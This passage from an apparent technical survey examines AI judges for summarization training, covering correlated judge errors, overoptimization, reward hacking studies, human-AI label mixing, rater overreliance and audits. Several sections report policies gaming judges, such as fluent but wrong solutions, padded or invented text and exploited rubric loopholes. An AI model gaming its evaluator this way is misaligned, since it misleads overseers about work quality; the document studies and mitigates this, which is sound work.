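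$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they assign. Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, assumes each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two independent models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 65\%$ of them. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

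The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because strong judges resemble other strong models, which deserve higher scores. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Self-preference therefore seems to be part of a wider preference for similar models.

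A comparison of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen wrong options at random. People working separately would probably also exceed the random rate, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

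Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge that relies on its own answer can't give a model credit for a correct answer when its own is wrong.

These questions test knowledge, whereas a judge of summaries can usually look at the source. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is much like checking a claim against a passage. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

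Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth from the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, although this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and may overstate their independence. If two judges each miss 20% of the errors in summaries, a correlation of 0.39 means that both miss the same error about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent.

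Some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

The argument for letting a model judge summaries written by a similar model is that checking can be easier than writing. A summarizer has to choose from the whole source and keep track of many facts at once, while a judge may need only a single passage to check one claim. A model that attributed a quotation to the wrong person could well detect the error when checking the summary.

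This argument is weaker for misunderstandings, since a model that misread an ironic passage may misread it again. It is weakest for omissions, because a judge without a checklist has to decide what matters in the source, which is the decision the summarizer got wrong.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the argument. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the difficult mathematics problems it was given. A stronger model started slightly below that level and reached 72.6% on new problems after training only on this judge's verdicts. The judge may have recognized solutions it could not have written. Its verdicts may also have just brought out ability the stronger model already had.

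The evidence from summaries is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the extra-small PaLM 2 model successfully labeled summaries for a policy of its own size. But when Feng and colleagues trained four reasoning models on scores from the models' own original versions, three models' scores fell.

An easy check only helps if the judge carries it out. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example in which a solution correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the solution, which was fluent and correct up to that last step.

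None of these experiments isolates the effect of shared errors. Researchers could test it by marking the real errors in one model's summaries, then comparing how many that model catches with how many an equally accurate but dissimilar model catches. Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking over writing may be larger when the model that checks differs from the one that writes.

### Overoptimization with human labels

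A policy can also exploit a reward model trained entirely on human labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised baseline. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' TL;DRs.

People liked the summaries more after light optimization against the reward model, but less after heavier optimization, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

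The researchers say a reward model copies its raters imperfectly because it has limited capacity and has seen relatively few comparisons of a narrow range of summaries. Training then searches for the summaries that score highest. A summary can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and overrating matters more as the search gets more intense. It is much easier for a policy to add a pointless "What should I do?", which the smaller reward model usually favored, than to improve a summary's coverage.

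When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, a cruder score than the reward models, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by the supervised baselines, but on only about 50% of pairs written by the trained policy, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with raters on 62% of the trained policy's pairs.

### Whether AI labels make it better or worse

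An advantage of AI labels is that a model judge can score each new summary as the policy writes it, which may be why Lee and colleagues got better results from direct scores than from a reward model.

Fresh scores avoid the errors that come from copying the judge, but they still contain the judge's own errors. Kenton and colleagues had their judge read every new solution eight times and used the average verdict as the reward. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined, and the verdicts became steadily less related to whether the answers were correct. Averaging eight verdicts would have removed much of the random error, so the policy was probably exploiting systematic errors to raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking.

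Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters) after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
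| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The best judge may not have caused the flat result, because this policy didn't clearly improve even when the reward was based on the correct answers. A larger policy gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on the correct answers, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 4 points. Wang used no drift penalty, so the declines are probably steeper than they would be in ordinary training.

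Of the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the one from the policy's own family was fooled least. Before training began, it was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment, the judge's accuracy seems to have mattered more than its family.

Open-ended answers show a similar pattern. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies then reviewed the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%,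 with no upward trend. The true figures may be higher, because the reviewers could share some of the judges' errors.

The weaker judge wrongly passed about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. All three mistakes could hide omissions in a summary. For example, a judge that has read the source may fill in a missing condition without noticing that the summary omits it.

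Even with the stronger judge, training also made the answers less accurate and less concise, though more complete, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's.

There is less evidence from summarization itself. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, a reward based on a model's confidence in its predictions led the policy to write mostly about users' activities and include little from the other sources. Information from those sources made only a small difference to the predictions, so leaving it out barely lowered the reward. By contrast, two of the researchers on Li and colleagues' topic-based project read 200 summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words. They think their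 reward for keeping to a target length helped.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the first one a policy exploits can be predicted before training. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems that some judges wrongly accept. For each kind, they measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates, called the weakness's exposure, determines how often the policy is rewarded for it early in training.

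For example, if a policy writes 256 answers per training step, and 4% of them have a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the policy gets about six undeserved rewards per step. If another flaw appears in only 0.3% of answers, the policy gets fewer than one undeserved reward per step from it, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right flaw in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. When the researchers blocked that flaw in two runs, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

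Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where few honest answers succeed, so an undeserved reward has more influence. Exposure also doesn't fully predict what happens later, because a flaw that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one.

The experiment used one small policy, and these flaws were so rare in its normal output that the researchers had to fine-tune it to produce them. Results might differ for summaries, where omissions are already common. If the same principle holds, shared errors are especially dangerous, because the mistakes a summarizer makes most often are also the ones its judge is most likely to accept. Lyu and colleagues' method suggests that a developer can check for this by counting each kind of error in the supervised baseline's summaries, measuring how often the judge overlooks it, and multiplying the two rates.

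### Remedies and how much they help

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that the drift penalty works, since people preferred the policies that stayed closer to the baseline. But the penalty only discourages text that would be unusual for the baseline. The baseline's summary of the beach post already left out the first date, so a policy isn't penalized for continuing to omit such details.

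*Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a summarizer of recorded speech that learned to produce repetitive or invented text its teacher model scored highly. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of the summarizer's outputs, then trained the summarizer on those preferences. New labels like these cover the summarizer's current mistakes, except those the new judge can't detect.

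Using judges from other model families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, two judges that each miss 20% of errors would both miss 12.5% of all errors if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they did not. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 compared with 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs contained judges from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, and estimated that its ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

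*BAITBENCH* (2026) found no clear evidence that Claude and GPT judges were more lenient toward agents from their own families when deciding whether the agents had cheated. A developer should therefore measure how much two judges' errors overlap on the summaries in question, rather than assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

**Changing what the judge sees or rewards.** Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to criticize solutions as well as write them, and showed the judge both the solution and the criticism. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without criticism and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. It also held up much better as training continued. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing at length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the judge's criteria at each training step, so that exploiting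 any one criterion earns reward less reliably. With this change, scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

Developers can't use the training score to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, even though the two policies trained with the weaker judge had stopped improving much earlier. The researchers found a better signal in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the criteria were removed. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the reviewers' highest score.

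Human ratings are a more direct check. With 200 comparisons for each saved version of a policy, the difference between two versions' win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so a developer could detect a drop of 10 points but not one of 3. Each check would cost about $134 for Reddit posts, at the 2023 price of $0.67 per comparison, and about $33,000 for sources of 100,000 tokens. If training replaces visible errors with ones that people overlook, the win rate will stay high and the developer will see no reason to stop training.

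## Dividing the labelling between models and people

People and models often overlook different errors, so a team may want labels from both. Lee and colleagues got no better policy from simply pooling the two kinds of label, so the team also has to decide which comparisons people should judge, how to handle disagreements, and how much of the model's opinion people should see.

### Sending each comparison to a person or a model

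The simplest rule is to keep the model's label when the model is confident and ask people about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this rule on fact-checking. Careful raters had marked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. A model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer.

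The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of online raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the human labels for those sentences and the model's labels for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

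By these figures, the model made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about. Under this rule, no person would see those 125. Sending every sentence to people would not fix this, because where the model was confident, people were right only about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the model. For summaries, the worry is that when a model fails to detect a missing condition, its confidence may stay high.

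In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider many ways of dividing a set of comparisons between people and a model, predict how well a reward model trained on each mixture would perform, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. A human label is therefore worth paying for only if it is likely to improve the reward model. According to Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, the experiments covered reward models and best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The experiments left open whether the benefit carries over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning or DPO. This gap matters because in Lee and colleagues' experiments the more accurate reward model did not give the better policy.

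Ding and colleagues tested their own method, published in October 2026, on trained policies. It uses other models to find comparisons where the labeler is probably wrong. If the labeler gives response A a probability $p$ of being preferred, and several reference models give it $\mu$ on average, the comparison's score is:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

This is the labeler's expected squared error if the reference models are right on average. An undecided labeler ($p = 0.5$) always scores 0.25. If the labeler gives A a probability of 0.9 and the reference models give it 0.3, the score is 0.57, so that comparison goes to a person first. This catches some of the confident errors the simple rule misses. But if the reference models also give A 0.9, the score is only 0.09, so an error that all the models share stays near the bottom of the list.

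The method also gives priority to people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly, and to any group the developer names. For summaries, such a group might be lawyers who need settlement terms that other readers would skip. The researchers tested it on the preferences of invented users, with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and labels from a 4-billion-parameter model for the rest. The resulting policies got 75% to 86% of the improvement that true labels for every comparison would have given. When the true labels went to the comparisons where the model was least certain, the policies got 40% to 49%.

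The three reference models were much stronger than the labeler, so a developer who had them might use them as labelers instead. In a small human check, 13 raters ranked responses for 96 cases, and on average they placed this method's policy about level with the one trained on all the true labels.

Another option is to have people label every pair but vary how many people see each one. *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, had five model judges vote on each of 106,995 pairs and used their level of agreement to decide how many people to assign. The people never saw the judges' votes, and only the people's labels counted. This approach saves less, but a person may still catch a mistake that all five judges make.

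### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A team can also have the AI labeler label everything, measure how far its labels differ from people's on a sample, and subtract the difference. Suppose a new summarizer beats an old one in 62% of 10,000 AI-labeled comparisons. People then judge 400 randomly chosen pairs that the AI labeler has also judged. On those pairs, the new summarizer wins 61% of the time by the AI labels and 55% by people's. The AI labels seem to run 6 points high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − (61 − 55) = 56%.

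If the labeler and the people disagree on a quarter of the 400 pairs, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 - 0.06^2}{400} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.025$$

The standard error is 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the human sample. The AI labels alone have a standard error of 0.5 points. Collecting more of them would reduce that error but would not correct the disagreement between the AI labels and people's judgments.

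The 400 human labels alone would have given 55%, also with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost nothing in this example. Applying half the adjustment gives 55 + 0.5 × (62 − 61) = 55.5%, with a slightly lower standard error of 2.2 points, equivalent to about 520 human labels. If the AI and human labels disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the full correction would have a standard error of 1.6 points, equivalent to more than 900 human labels. Agreement that high is unlikely for summaries, since Lee and colleagues' best labeler disagreed with raters on 22% of pairs even when the raters were confident.

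Choosing the sample well can reduce error by most of the amount that a correction would. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts items into ten bands by the judge's score and has people label a share of each band in proportion to its size. The human labels are then averaged, so the judge's scores affect only which items people see. In the main tests, which did not include summaries, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

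Liu and colleagues also tried taking more labels from some bands than from others. This sometimes helped more, but it could make the estimate worse when people's answers varied on items the judge was confident about. A more accurate estimate for each system also didn't always make it easier to identify the best one.

"Corrected" here means closer to what people would have said. Suppose the new summarizer really is better on 61% of the pairs, but the raters overlooked invented details in the old one's summaries. The correction then replaces a nearly right estimate of 62% with a wrong one of 56%.

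### Using the correction in training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. With $N$ AI-labeled pairs and $n$ pairs that also have a human label, the corrected loss is:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the AI label and $z$ is the human one. The first term corresponds to the 62% in the example, and the second to the 6-point difference. If the human-labeled summaries came from a different model, the weights $w_j$ give more influence to the pairs that most resemble the AI-labeled ones.

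The method assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy is flexible enough to represent the best solution. The two sets of summaries must also overlap, because no weight can make up for a kind of summary that people never judged. Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times:

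$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

$\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, $\epsilon$ measures the overlap, $v$ is the complexity of the set of possible policies, and $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. The last term accounts for error in estimating the weights. Cutting disagreement from 24% to 6% shrinks the middle term as much as quadrupling the number of human labels. But the constant is unknown, and $v$ is probably enormous for a language model, so a team can't use the result to work out how many labels to buy.

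A second method drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's summary to the baseline's. It then trains the policy to raise that estimate. If the AI labels and the weights are accurate enough and there are more AI labels than human ones, this estimate eventually has a smaller error than one from human labels alone.

The researchers tested both methods on Reddit posts. In the first two tests, they simulated AI labels by reversing 40% of the trusted labels at random, then restored the trusted labels on 20% of the pairs. In the third, the AI labels came from one language model and the trusted labels from another, and the two sets of labels matched on 78% of pairs. Model judges compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries.

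| Labels used in training | Corrected DPO, random errors | Second method, random errors | Second method, labels from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 47.8% | 53.5% | 55.6% |
| Mixed, uncorrected | 65.0% | 66.2% | 77.6% |
| Mixed, corrected | 78.8% | 71.7% | 79.0% |
| All trusted | 80.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% |

In the first test, the correction closed 90% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels, but only 29% and 21% in the other two. Giving the trusted labels extra weight in the third test raised the win rate to 82.4%, a bigger gain than the correction produced.

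Only the first test used human labels, and its errors were random, the kind that does the least lasting harm. In a dialogue experiment where a weaker model supplied the AI labels, the corrected DPO closed 60% of the gap, compared with 92% when the errors were random. The comparisons also leave out a policy trained on the trusted labels alone, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

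Ding and colleagues tried a similar correction after choosing which comparisons people should label. It barely changed the average result but helped the users the policy served worst. Together with the sampling results, this suggests that a team should first choose the human sample carefully and then test whether a correction helps further.

Training on corrected labels also passes human biases on to the policy. If raters forgive one false detail in a mostly accurate summary, as the averaging bias hypothesis predicts, the correction will make an AI labeler's stricter labels more lenient.

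### Helping people find flaws

If people's labels are the standard, a model might be more useful for improving them than for replacing them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI, which used summaries of one topic within a passage, such as a story's setting. In one story, a quiet king takes the narrator adventuring, and the last words reveal that the king is a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. A useful critique is that it should mention the game.

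The researchers trained a model to write both summaries and critiques. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others. A third group contained a flaw that people had deliberately made hard to spot.

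Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. The summary's author considered 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% without critiques, so the increase didn't come just from accepting more bad criticisms. In the model's own summaries, raters found at least one flaw 78% of the time with critiques and 54% without. The largest increase was in omissions, but many of the extra flaws were minor.

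Saunders and colleagues also compared the flaws a model can recognize with those it can state. They had the model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's estimate of the probability that each was flawed or its written critiques, with people judging how serious each criticism was. The model's estimates picked better summaries, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. A model may therefore have useful information about a summary's flaws that its critiques don't give the rater. Another possible explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that the model recognized the writing style of people whose summaries were often flawed. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better.

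Listing flaws is also different from choosing between two summaries. The researchers first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with, and they didn't train a policy on the assisted judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some evidence about preference labels for general responses, reporting agreement with trusted human labels for two categories of pairs. People without a language model's help agreed on 81% and 76% of pairs, while people guiding a model's labels reached 87% and 77%. Retrieving relevant examples raised agreement to 93% and 84%. The help mattered most for objective questions, where a model with tools can check the answer. Faithfulness is closer to an objective question than coverage is.

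### When raters lean on the model

A model's help is risky if raters adopt its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation may always defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance for raters on the 280 sentences their model was least sure about. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was correct. But when it was wrong, they did worse than raters with no help, despite an on-screen warning that the material could be misleading. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was correct and did not reduce it where the verdict was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

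Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the uncertain sentences were labelled by a majority of these assisted raters. Part of the gain may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and the same people could take part again. In a final round, overall accuracy was 90.3% when a majority of more experienced raters labelled the uncertain sentences without assistance. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's full output lowered accuracy. A team would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistance still helps.

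Raters rely on suggestions even more when there is no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The majority of five people chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they were shown those labels. People who saw the suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident. The theme of basing decisions on data appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

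This also undermines labeler agreement as a check. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (out of 1) when measured against the assisted labels, although its own labels hadn't changed. A team that shows raters the AI labels therefore learns very little from high agreement between the two.

A similar effect may occur when people judge longer texts. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this could easily be chance, but a shared critique would probably pull ratings together. If it does, averaging several raters removes less error.

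One safeguard is to have raters answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying text by the speaker's attributes, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own. The model still found some examples that the annotators had missed. For summaries, a rater could choose between two summaries, read the model's critiques with supporting quotations, and then record a second choice. Researchers could still use the first choices to measure agreement.

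### Auditing summaries of long sources

All these arrangements assume that a person can judge the summaries well. In 2023, a human label for a source of 100,000 tokens cost about $165, so the 400 labels in the earlier example would cost about $66,000. For long sources, a team may only be able to afford a small but careful audit of the finished labels or summaries.

One option is to hire raters who already know the source. FABLES hired people who had already read the novels, so it did not have to pay for reading time. Experts in a field are another possibility, but their time is expensive. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries, an average of more than 36 minutes per summary.

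Readers who already know the document can notice an omission without a checklist, so their audit is the best one for checking coverage. But they may have forgotten minor events, and they may fill a gap in the summary from memory without realizing that a new reader couldn't. They also share their profession's or readership's assumptions about what matters. A new document may have no independent readers, and the people who know an internal report best are often its authors, who may prefer a flattering summary.

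*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviewers at the AAAI-26 conference and tests them on full papers containing deliberate errors. A planted error counted only if the passage it replaced matched the original file and the edited paper still compiled. A team can test an AI judge of summaries in a similar way, by changing a detail or deleting an important fact in a summary and checking whether the judge prefers the undamaged version. Nobody has to read the whole source, but someone has to know that the original detail was right.

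Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 30 of them, along with 60 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught 60% of both, so there were about 100 real errors and about 40 remain. Real errors are often harder to find, though, so more may remain. An obvious plant, like the Dubai hotel with Hudson River views that Schmidtová and colleagues used, mainly tests whether a reviewer is paying attention. This audit also misses any kind of error nobody thought to plant, including misreadings the judge shares with the test's designer.

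A person can pick claims at random from the summaries and search the source text for evidence. The sample has to include claims that the model judge approved. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a model judge scored 103 summaries for faithfulness, and people reviewed only the 23 that got less than a perfect score. This showed what kinds of error the judge was finding, but it couldn't reveal any that the judge had missed in the other 80.

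Even if 100 random claims are all supported, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, more than half of all summaries with 25 claims would contain an error. A person searching for evidence can also miss a false claim that no single passage contradicts, such as the claim about a confrontation in *Yellowface* that never happens.

Like other claim checking, this audit misses omissions. To look for them, a team can give people random passages from the source and ask whether the summary leaves out anything important in them. This takes little time, since each person reads only a few pages. But, as with the locked drawer, a passage's importance may only become clear later in the source.
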